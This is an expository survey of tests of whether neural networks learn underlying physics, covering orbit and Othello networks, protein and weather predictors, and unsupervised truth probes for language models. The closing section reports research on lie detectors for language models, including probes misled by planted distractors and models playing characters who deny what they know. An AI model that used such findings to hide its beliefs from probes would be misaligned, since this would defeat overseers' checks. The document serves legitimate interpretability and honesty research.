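Force is only one quantity that depends on the state of a solar system, so Vafa and colleagues wanted a more general test of whether a network relies on a given world model when it learns something new. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate certain kinds of pattern from limited data. Their test, the inductive bias probe, fine-tunes copies of a network on many small invented tasks and compares their answers. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read the network's internal activity.

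For example, suppose a network has learned to predict moves along a line. A player starts at position 1 and can go left, go right or stay. Consider four inputs:

- A is "right", which ends at position 2.
- B is "right, stay", which also ends at position 2.
- C is "right, right", which ends at position 3.
- D is "right, right, stay", which also ends at position 3.

The researchers toss a coin to label each position 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the network on some labelled sequences, record its answers for others, and start again with new labels. Four rounds might go like this:

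| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The probe's two simple measures are

respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

Each round has two pairs of inputs with the same state, A with B and C with D. Over four rounds, the learner gave both inputs the same answer in seven of these eight pairs, so the first measure is 0.875. Each round also has four pairs with different states. The learner gave the two inputs different answers in two of these 16 pairs, so the second measure is 0.125. A learner that always based its answers on position would score 1 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second, which is below 1 because two positions share a label in half of the rounds. Vafa and colleagues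 rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network.

A network scores lower on the first measure if it splits a state, as this one did with A and B in the third round, and lower on the second if it merges different states. Both measures are necessary because a network that gave every input the same answer would score perfectly on the first.

The state of an orbit is a set of continuous numbers, so the researchers used a graded version of the test. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' positions, velocities and masses. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

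### Results for the line and for Othello

The researchers tested five types of network on a line with five positions. All five types always chose a legal next move as their first choice. But the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks did better on shorter lines.

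In Othello, the transformer's first choice was a legal move 99.9% of the time. On the small tasks, it scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore not improved the network's ability to treat equal boards alike, and had made it more likely to treat different boards as the same.

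The transformer mostly merged boards that allow the same next moves. On the second measure, it scored 0.62 for pairs of different boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves. The other four types of network showed the same tendency. Networks fine-tuned to draw the whole board often made mistakes but still drew boards that allowed exactly the right moves. We would expect this from the training, which rewarded a network for telling apart two boards with the same legal moves only if the difference mattered later.

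These results need not conflict with the experiments in which editing a network's internal board changed its moves to match. A network can use a board to choose moves and still rely on which moves are legal when it learns a new task. The probe also used only ten-move openings, so it covers a small part of the game.

Vafa and colleagues also found evidence more favourable to the networks when they fine-tuned transformers to identify which colour had more discs on the board. A transformer first trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. The first had clearly learned a lot about the board from predicting moves, even though it scored badly on the probe. Across the five types of network, those with better probe scores tended to do better on such questions, but five is a small sample.

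### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argued that the orbit network's design had kept it from learning forces. They first pointed to the 7,000 bins. Each bin was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn the layout of space from the data, including that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501.

Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa's team had released. They looked for the direction in its representations of the bins that best matched the true coordinate, and found an R² of about 0.86. The representations preserved the rough layout, but points on a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clusters. Because the force depends on distance, they considered such a poor map a "deal breaker" for learning Newton's law.

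They then measured how the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D, using small transformers and simple waves instead of orbits. The part of the variation that the map failed to capture was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, an engineer who doubles the number of bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Vafa and colleagues had also tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was because a network predicting a long path has to use its own earlier predictions as input, and small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount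 of noise (0.1, for orbits whose average size was between 0.5 and 2), networks that used ordinary numbers predicted better than the best networks with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

With a window of 100 positions, which covered the whole recorded path, these networks still encoded the shape of the orbit more strongly than the forces. Their internal activity encoded the ellipse's length, width and orientation almost perfectly. When Liu and colleagues cut the window to the last two positions, which are all that Newton's method needs, the networks encoded the forces more strongly than the shape.

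| Positions the network can see | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves 10% of the variation unexplained, while an R² of 0.999 leaves 0.1%, so the differences are large. But each network also contained a fair amount of information about the other account's quantities, and windows of intermediate length gave intermediate results.

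The networks with long windows also predicted future positions more accurately, because an error in one position affects an ellipse fitted to many positions less than it affects a calculation from only two. Choosing the network with the best predictions would therefore have meant choosing the one with the less precise record of the force.

The short window worked partly because Liu and colleagues had simplified the problem by giving every star the same mass, so the force per unit of the planet's mass depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's velocity but not its star's mass, so a network with a window of two could not have computed the force.

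### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their network before testing it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this may have damaged the knowledge it was meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and used a linear probe to read the force from its internal activity. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw coordinates, so much of the probe's accuracy came from what the network had computed. After full fine-tuning on forces, the network's own predictions had a correlation of just 0.05, and about −0.9 for Jupiter, as if the sun were pushing the planet away.

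Fine-tuning mostly changed the deeper layers, where individual units then tracked the planet's speed and distance from the star less closely. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data. Our solar system has only one star, so the star's mass never varied, and the network could reduce its error with shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

They also found the opposite error. Networks they had trained on simulated supernovae predicted them badly, and a linear probe for energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised this to 0.71. But the fine-tuned network had learned the energy from the new examples, so the higher correlation was little evidence of what it had learned before.

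This objection is strong against the test on our own solar system but weaker against the test on force strengths, for which Vafa and colleagues had fine-tuned the network on thousands of systems with many different stars. Internò and colleagues' comparison also isn't quite even, because their linear probe was trained on 10,000 varied orbits and the fine-tuned network on a few similar ones.

The force they found was only approximate, too. For Venus the correlation fell to about 0.4, and for Uranus the strength of the force was off by about 70%. When they ran symbolic regression on the probe's readings, the best formula contained the correct 1/r² term plus a leftover term made of sines. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, which is lower than the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues measured for forces in the network they called Keplerian, although the two teams used different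 orbits. By Liu and colleagues' standard, the untouched network had not learned Newton's account. Still, it held far more information about forces than Vafa and colleagues' results suggest, despite its poor map of the bins.

A linear probe can show that information about the force is present, while fine-tuning shows whether the network relies on it when learning a new task from a few examples. A physicist who learns a new problem still knows how far away the planet is. If a network loses that information during fine-tuning, its information about forces is less useful than a physicist's, but it may have been there before.

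### What a Keplerian network knows

The Keplerian network got more right than its predictions. The orbits in its training data were ellipses, and its internal activity encoded their shape accurately. Kepler surely knew something about the planets, though he had no law of gravity. The image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark is a much worse case than this network.

The Keplerian network lacks an account that would carry over to other problems. Nothing in its training favoured one because, unlike the agents in the theorems, the network had a single task in an unchanging world. Both accounts fitted that task, so the length of the window decided which one the network learned more precisely. By contrast, Lemos and colleagues, whom Vafa and colleagues cite, built Newton's laws of motion into a network and then recovered the law of gravity from it.

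Researchers who build in such assumptions usually know the answer already. Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they knew the form of Newton's equations. But their assumption is fairly weak. It is only that the recent past is enough to predict what comes next, and it includes nothing about gravity or squared distances, so the network still had to learn the force.

Liu's and Internò's teams both read out the force from a network, but it is unknown whether the network would use that force as Newton did. A stronger test would be to change the network's representation of the force and see whether the predicted path bends as Newton's laws require. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that learn mechanisms will cope better with unfamiliar situations.

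## Tests of protein and weather predictors

Scientists know the physics behind proteins and weather but can't solve the equations exactly for thousands of atoms or a whole atmosphere, so there is no short formula like Newton's law to look for inside a network.

Researchers can find cases where the physics is clear and a memorised pattern would give a different answer. Many drugs, for example, work by sitting in a pocket on a protein's surface. If someone fills the pocket with bulky atoms, the drug no longer fits. A predictor that still puts the drug there must be relying on something other than the fit.

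### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds, that folds into a particular shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids.

The program first searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences. The comparison gives clues about which parts of the chain touch. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 20 attracts a negatively charged one at position 85, which helps hold the protein together. If a mutation makes position 20 negative, the protein may become unstable unless position 85 turns positive. Over millions of years such pairs tend to change together, so positions that change together probably touch.

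The network collects these clues in a table with an entry for every pair of positions, and revises the table many times. According to Kieval's *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, the network's designers built in the triangle inequality: if A is 5 units from B, and B is 5 units from C, then A can't be more than 10 units from C. The last part of the network places the atoms in space and gives each amino acid a confidence score.

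In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a competition to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström wide. According to King, a public database now contains AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

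### Energy or memory

A real protein folds into one of the arrangements of its atoms that have the least energy. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (2022), James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued that AlphaFold 2 had learned an approximation of the function that relates a protein's shape to its energy. In their view, the network needs the related sequences mainly to find the right region among an enormous number of possible shapes, and can then evaluate a shape without them.

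To test this, they withheld the related sequences and gave the network a protein's own sequence and a candidate shape. The network's confidence ranked good and bad candidates at least as accurately as the best existing methods. That would be surprising if the network could only look up relatives. However, a score for how much a shape resembles known proteins might also rank the candidates well, since known proteins have low energy.

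Proteins that switch between two different folds distinguish these explanations better, because both folds have low energy but one may be much more common in the training data. Chakravarty and colleagues generated more than 280,000 predictions for 93 such proteins in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024). AlphaFold predicted both folds for only about 35% of them, although both were probably in its training data. It succeeded with one of seven fold-switching proteins from outside that data. A learned energy function should also separate low-energy shapes from high-energy ones, but AlphaFold's confidence scores failed to do so.

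The two studies are compatible if the network's scoring is good near the shapes it trained on and poor elsewhere. The scoring would then work as an energy function only for familiar folds.

### Altered binding sites

AlphaFold 3 and several rivals predict the shape of a protein together with a smaller molecule attached to it, a task called co-folding. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four of these models by redesigning the pocket where the smaller molecule binds. Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. They replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP, and ran physical simulations to estimate whether the ATP would stay bound.

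| Replacement for the pocket's amino acids | Simulated chance that ATP stays bound | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the pocket |
| The smallest amino acid (glycine) | 42% | ATP in the pocket, in much the same position |
| A bulky, water-repelling one (phenylalanine) | 0% | ATP in the pocket or close to it, sometimes overlapping the protein |
| Ones with opposite size and polarity | 0% | ATP still in the pocket, sometimes overlapping the protein |

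They then repeated the three alterations on 285 pairs of proteins and small molecules, using only AlphaFold 3. Among its high-confidence predictions, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 ångström of its true position in 78% of the unaltered pairs, and still placed it there in 42% to 52% of the altered ones. So more than half of the molecules it had placed correctly stayed where they were after the alterations, and high confidence did not rule out this error.

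The models' failure with the bulky replacements counts against them more than the glycine result does, because the glycine test is less fair. Glycine removes the attractions that held the ATP but leaves an open space, and the simulations suggest that ATP would still be there 42% of the time.

The results were more mixed when Masters and colleagues changed the small molecule. They attached methyl groups, small clusters of carbon and hydrogen, to a glucose molecule one at a time. In their simulations, the chance that the glucose stayed bound fell from 91% to 81% with one group, 6% with two and zero with three. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out gradually as groups were added, which is roughly right. Chai-1, another of the models, ejected it at the first group. The researchers praised this as the expected response, but in their own simulations the glucose usually stayed bound with one group attached.

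Part of the failure comes from what the models receive as input. CDK2 has 298 amino acids, so a search with 11 of them changed probably returns the same related sequences as before, and most of the input still describes a protein that binds ATP. The training data also contain very few examples of molecules that don't bind.

### Newer protein models

*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions with measured shapes for single mutations, which biologists study and which are less artificial than replacing a whole pocket. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, a newer open model, were about equally weak at predicting how much a mutation deforms a protein, particularly when the deformation is large.

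They do much better with new molecules in a familiar pocket. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) used 489 unpublished structures of molecules bound to one protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the molecules within 2 ångström, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. A conventional docking program, which tries out positions and scores them with simplified physics, placed 40%. AlphaFold 3 did no worse on molecules unlike any in the training data than on familiar ones.

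That is generalisation to new chemistry, but the pocket was not new. Up to 326 of the same laboratory's molecules, bound to the same protein, were public before the models' training data ended. The models also did badly whenever the pocket had to move. In 20 of the structures a loop of the protein swings open by about 8 ångström, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. It correctly predicted a smaller twist in four of the 19 cases where it occurs, and wrongly predicted it in eight where it doesn't. Kim and colleagues concluded that the models learn specific patterns of interaction rather than a deeper physics.

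Models make worse errors when the pocket is unfamiliar. The cancer drug zovegalisib binds to a hidden pocket on its target, but in *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models*, every model tested put it in the site where ATP binds, about 16 ångströms away. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, Walters describes a comparison across many proteins in which accuracy fell almost linearly as similarity to the training data decreased. Kim's team found no such trend, presumably because all their molecules bound to the same well-studied pocket.

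Boltz-2 also predicts how strongly a molecule binds. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports that, on a difficult set of candidate drugs, Boltz-2 scored a true binder above a false one about 75% of the time, compared with roughly 58% to 65% for docking programs. But Bret and colleagues found that its predictions stayed the same after they mutated key parts of the binding site, and in some cases even after they substituted a different protein. If the predictions don't depend on the protein, the model may be recognising molecules that tend to bind to proteins in general.

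However, there is weak evidence that Boltz-2 learned physics. A researcher named Chen inferred this after noticing that its predictions didn't repeat an error in its training data. A network that interpolates between many similar examples could also smooth over one bad entry, though. Boltz-2 did very badly on molecular glues, drugs that hold two proteins together, which are probably rare in its training data. For four of six protein targets, its predictions had either no correlation or a negative correlation with the measurements.

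### A shape that was not in the training data

The most interesting evidence that Boltz-2 has learned some physics comes from *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026). Each run of Boltz-2 starts from random noise and produces one possible shape for a molecule, so the model implicitly gives every shape a probability. Physics determines what fraction of its time a real molecule spends in each shape. Hasyim compared these fractions with the model's probabilities, using a method that steers the model toward its rarest outputs and then corrects for the steering.

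Boltz-2's probabilities were badly wrong. In experiments, chignolin, a protein of ten amino acids, is unfolded about 45% of the time. Boltz-2 gave it a 0.0025% chance of leaving its folded state, which is 18,000 times too low.

Boltz-2 did better on shapes. EF-Tu, a protein that bacteria use to build other proteins, has a compact form and an open form, both in the training data. Hasyim found a half-open form between them that matches nothing in the training data. One standard formula for the energy of a set of atoms has a minimum exactly at this shape, as we would expect if the protein could really settle there. A second formula has no minimum there, and nobody has observed the shape in a laboratory. If the shape is real, Boltz-2 got it from something more general than stored examples. The model gave it a probability of only 0.018%, so ordinary use would almost never produce it.

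Boltz-2's predictions also changed sensibly when two drugs competed for a pocket. Given one drug and the protein p38α, it put the drug in the ATP site with a probability of 99.97%. When a second drug took that site, Boltz-2 put the first in another pocket with a probability of 99.99%. Both arrangements are correct, but they were in the training data, so the model could have produced them from memory.

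### How weather networks forecast

Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air in each box, a few minutes at a time. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, contains none of these equations. It describes the weather with 227 numbers, such as temperature, wind and humidity at various heights, for each of about a million points around the globe. From the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, it predicts the weather six hours ahead. It then treats its prediction as the current weather and repeats the step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

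GraphCast passes information along a mesh of short and long links between places, so a storm can affect the forecast for both nearby and distant regions. It learned from 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. It beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures and took less than a minute to run. Its training still drew on physics, because ERA5 uses a conventional weather model to fill the gaps between observations.

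### Artificial disturbances

Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested Pangu-Weather, a similar network from Huawei, in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024). They started from the average weather of a season, which looks like no actual day because it has no storms or fronts. They adjusted the network's output to hold this average steady, added one disturbance and watched what the network predicted.

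They ran four experiments, each with an outcome that meteorologists know from theory or from conventional models:

- A constant source of heat in the tropics produced the pattern of winds that theorists had worked out decades earlier, along with waves that spread toward the poles.
- A small disturbance in the jet stream over the North Pacific grew into a realistic storm with fronts.
- When they changed the pressure and left the winds alone, the winds came into balance with the new pressure within about six hours.
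- A weak area of low pressure in the Atlantic grew into a hurricane, but only if the pressure was at least about 4 hectopascals below its surroundings. With no moisture in the air, no hurricane formed.

The last result is correct, because hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour. It is also the easiest to explain by association, since dry air and hurricanes rarely occur together in the training data. The response to tropical heating is harder to explain that way. It had the right form both near the heating and far away, although nothing in the records looks like a single fixed source of heat in an otherwise average atmosphere. This is hard to explain if such networks only match whole weather maps with past ones.

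Tobias Selz and George Craig had already found a test that Pangu-Weather fails. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), they made tiny changes to the starting weather. In the real atmosphere such changes grow very fast at first, which is why nobody can forecast the weather in detail months ahead. In the network they grew far too slowly, as if the weather were predictable without limit. Larger changes, about the size of ordinary measurement errors, grew at roughly the right rate. No two days in the historical record have nearly identical weather, so the network had little chance to learn from training how tiny differences grow.

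### Withholding the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) changed the training data instead of the starting weather. They trained one version of FourCastNet, another forecasting network, on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and a second version on the same data without Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, which have sustained winds of at least 178 kilometres per hour. They then tested both on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose winds reach at least 252 kilometres per hour.

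The two versions forecast the world's weather about equally well overall, but the version trained without strong cyclones couldn't forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. A conventional model doesn't have this problem in principle, because it uses the same equations for strong and weak winds. An ordinary test score would not have shown the difference, since the strongest cyclones are a tiny part of the world's weather.

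In two more versions, the researchers removed strong cyclones from the training data for just one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions still had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin. This surprised the researchers, because the input data implicitly indicate a storm's region, so a network could easily have learned separate patterns for each ocean. What the networks learned about strong cyclones carried over between basins, but what they learned about weak cyclones didn't carry over to strong ones.

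Sun's team found the same pattern in a real event. In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai about twice as much rain as the region's highest total in the training data, and GraphCast forecast it eight days ahead. The team attributed this success to "translocation" from similar or stronger storms in other parts of the world, and found no sign that GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker ones. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang et al., 2025) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third network with the leading conventional model. The networks had larger errors for record heat, cold and wind, and the errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

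These experiments show fairly precisely where the networks stop being reliable, but provide much less evidence about why they are reliable up to that point. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight hung on it until the weight becomes too great. An engineer who has measured only light weights may have found a real law of springs and will still be wrong about heavy ones, as will someone who only copied a table of past measurements. Similarly, a network that fails on Category 5 storms may have learned a good approximation to the dynamics of weaker storms, or it may have stored many typical storm histories. Hakim and Masanam's results favour the first explanation, but to settle the question researchers would have to look inside the network and intervene, as they did with the Othello network.

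Success has a similar limit because it rules out only the shortcuts that would have failed under the new conditions, as with the cancer detector tested at a second hospital.

### Whether the models represent their targets

In a separate debate from the no-miracles arguments that use AlphaFold and GraphCast, philosophers of science disagree about whether such networks represent proteins or weather. One reason for doubt is that a network doesn't resemble its target. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, replies that many respectable scientific models don't resemble their targets either. The economist Thomas Schelling, for example, modelled segregation in cities with a checkerboard on which each piece moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Moving costs nothing, nobody discriminates, and no real city is like this. Yet even a mild preference for similar neighbours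 produces a segregated board, which shows how a real city could become segregated.

Sullivan suggests treating such networks as highly simplified "toy models". On one view of representation, a model represents its target if some key translates facts about the model into true claims about the target. For example, someone who knows that an image is a photographic negative can learn as much about a face from it as from the print. Readers who reject this view can instead ask where the model's simplifications stop being harmless. Sullivan calls this idealisation failure and leaves a full account of it for later.

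Stress tests can supply part of that account. AlphaFold 3 in effect treats the pocket of the COVID-19 protein as rigid. This did little harm to predictions of where a molecule sits, which were often right even when the predicted loop was wrong, but it ruined predictions of the loop itself. The translation key is less helpful because it excludes so little. With a suitable key, even the harbour network that copied old gauge readings would count as representing the tide.

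Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A network's inputs and outputs clearly stand for things, such as a temperature or the position of an atom, and Duede asks whether anything in between does too. In a simple statistical formula, each coefficient has a meaning, such as the effect of height on weight. Duede finds no good reason to think that the hidden units of a deep network have meanings of this kind, and so places networks among highly idealised models. In Duede's view, images that highlight which pixels mattered to a network don't change this, because many different explanations fit the same highlights.

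The protein tests mostly support Duede's argument. A model that leaves ATP overlapping the atoms of a blocked pocket is not tracking which atoms are in the way. But Duede's argument concerns what the evidence justified in 2023, and it doesn't rule out better evidence later. Researchers have found internal states with specific meanings in the networks for Othello and modular addition, but no test described here has found such states in AlphaFold 3 or GraphCast.

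Duede also remarks that networks fail outside the data they trained on, which seems to separate them from "minimal models", idealised models that work because they capture what many different systems have in common. The tests that left cyclones out of FourCastNet's training data confirm this failure for storm strength. But the model's transfer between oceans suggests that it had at least found something that storms in different places have in common.

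According to Kieval, a generic network applied to a scientific problem without any theory of the subject is a prediction device and doesn't represent its target. If the designers build in what they know about the subject, as with AlphaFold 2's triangles, users have some reason to trust that the network has picked up real structure. Kieval counts this as enough for representation in a modest sense.

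AlphaFold 3 dropped several of AlphaFold 2's built-in chemical rules, including a penalty for impossible arrangements of bonds. Boltz-2, a model of the same kind, often gets the handedness of molecules wrong. The antibiotic aurodox has 11 places where the atoms could be arranged in either of two mirror-image ways, and Hasyim found that at eight of them Boltz-2's arrangement was more or less random. Hasyim had left off Boltz-2's optional correction for handedness, and the network hadn't learned handedness well enough from examples to get it right without that correction.

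A network's design is a reason to expect certain successes, but tests are better evidence of whether they occurred. AlphaFold 2's design encourages geometrically consistent distances between amino acids, yet it still seems to have memorised folds. Pangu-Weather's design includes some facts about the Earth's geometry but no laws of motion, yet it passed four tests of atmospheric dynamics.

Kieval wouldn't accept probes and interventions as a substitute for built-in theory. They may show that a network uses accurate information about its target, but for Kieval, people must be able to reason with a scientific representation. That is a reasonable requirement for a scientist's model, but a network could fail it and still contain accurate information.

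## Experiments that treat a language model's self-consistency as a sign of truth

According to the isolation objection to coherentism, beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be wrong about the world. Researchers can measure how often this happens in language models by selecting a model's answers for consistency alone, then comparing them with an answer key. If coherence were a good sign of truth, most of the selected answers would be right.

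Most of these researchers want a method that works without an answer key, because people can't write one for questions that are too hard for them.

### A probe trained on consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a sign of truth in models' internal activity. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A linear probe then converts the model's internal activity for each text into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true.

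Researchers usually train a truth probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues used no labels. They adjusted the probe to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = [p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + [the smaller of p₁ and p₂]²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the probe assigns to the "Yes" and "No" texts being true. The first term is zero when they add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes uncertain outputs.

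If a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to both texts would have a loss of 0.25. But a probe that gave 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", in effect denying that cats are mammals, would also have a loss of 0.05.

A probe that tracks the truth therefore gets the same loss as one that tracks its opposite. Burns and colleagues scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, then kept the better score, so no probe could score below 50%. They also described a way to tell which version is correct without labels, using sentences joined by "and".

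Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Putting a series of wrong answers in the prompt lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe could still recover correct answers from the model's internal activity that no longer appeared in its output.

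### Other features that pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a low loss has no special connection with truth. Take any rule that sorts questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, and let the probe give h to the "Yes" text and 1 − h to the "No" text. The first term is then

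[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

and the second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. By this measure, a probe that counts letters is as good as a perfect probe for truth.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A linear probe can only use features that are easy to read from the model's activity. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether adding an irrelevant feature would change what the probes detected. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, which the probes should have sorted into positive and negative. With Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes instead detected the added word with 100% accuracy.

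Real texts rarely end in "Banana", so another experiment used more natural text. Its prompts introduced a character called Alice, described her as an expert on film reviews, and included a random opinion from her on each review. The probes' outputs then matched Alice's opinion regardless of the review.

In a subtler version, Alice never stated an opinion on the final question. The task was to identify a text's topic, and the examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the consistency probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but still did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

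Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the right answers were available inside the models, but training with the consistency terms did not find them. Those terms may also have contributed little to the original success. Farquhar and colleagues compared the consistency-trained probes with a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the data varies most and ignores consistency. The two methods agreed on more answers than their accuracies alone would explain. Truth may simply have been the most prominent feature in the original experiments.

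Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter consistency requirements would solve the problem. Keeping track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. They concede that their probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs at all. When the text stated her opinion, for example, a probe could have succeeded by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurred twice.

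### Failures with the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had reached a similar conclusion using very simple sentences in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained consistency probes on facts and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. In the last layer of the model they studied, the probe had learned to detect negation, giving an average of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one. This happened even though they had applied the step in Burns and colleagues' method that is meant to remove exactly this difference.

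Probes trained with labels also failed. Their accuracy was about 81% to 83% on scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% on negated versions of those facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

In these experiments, consistency is more useful for finding a probe's errors than for showing that its answers are true. If a probe labels both a sentence and its negation true, one of those labels must be wrong, and a researcher can tell this without knowing which one.

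Levinstein and Herrmann gave examples of properties that a probe might find instead of truth, including "true and commonly believed". This property fails the consistency test on obscure truths, because neither the statement nor its negation has it. "Accepted by scientists" fails on open questions for the same reason. "Believed by most people" is a better example. If everyone has taken a side on a question and there is no tie, most people believe either the statement or its negation, but not both. A probe for popular opinion could then get a perfect consistency score while being wrong wherever most people are wrong.

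### Newer truth probes

Later work explains part of the trouble with negation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements in a model's early layers classified similar statements almost perfectly but got negated ones almost exactly backwards. The same kind of probe worked for both in the middle layers. Perhaps the early layers represent the association between "Paris" and "France" before the model has processed the "not". The choice of layer is probably not the whole explanation, though, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes read some of the last layers.

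Negation is only one way to change a sentence. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that models' internal representations of true and false statements became harder to tell apart after superficial changes to how the statements were presented. The effect appeared across several kinds of probe and model families. It was weaker for some subjects than for others, but the amount of training text about a subject didn't seem to explain why.

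A probe can also correctly identify what a model treats as true when the model is wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to answers that models had written. The probes seemed to track what the model treated as true, even when it was false. Their readings helped predict whether a model would take back a wrong answer.

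Some researchers now use consistency as a sign of belief and check truth separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, counts a model as having a belief if its answers to several related questions agree. Larger models pass this check more often. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) asks a model each question five times in its normal role as a helpful assistant and keeps only the questions it answers consistently and, according to the answer key, correctly. It does this to test whether probes can still recover these answers when the model plays a character who denies them.

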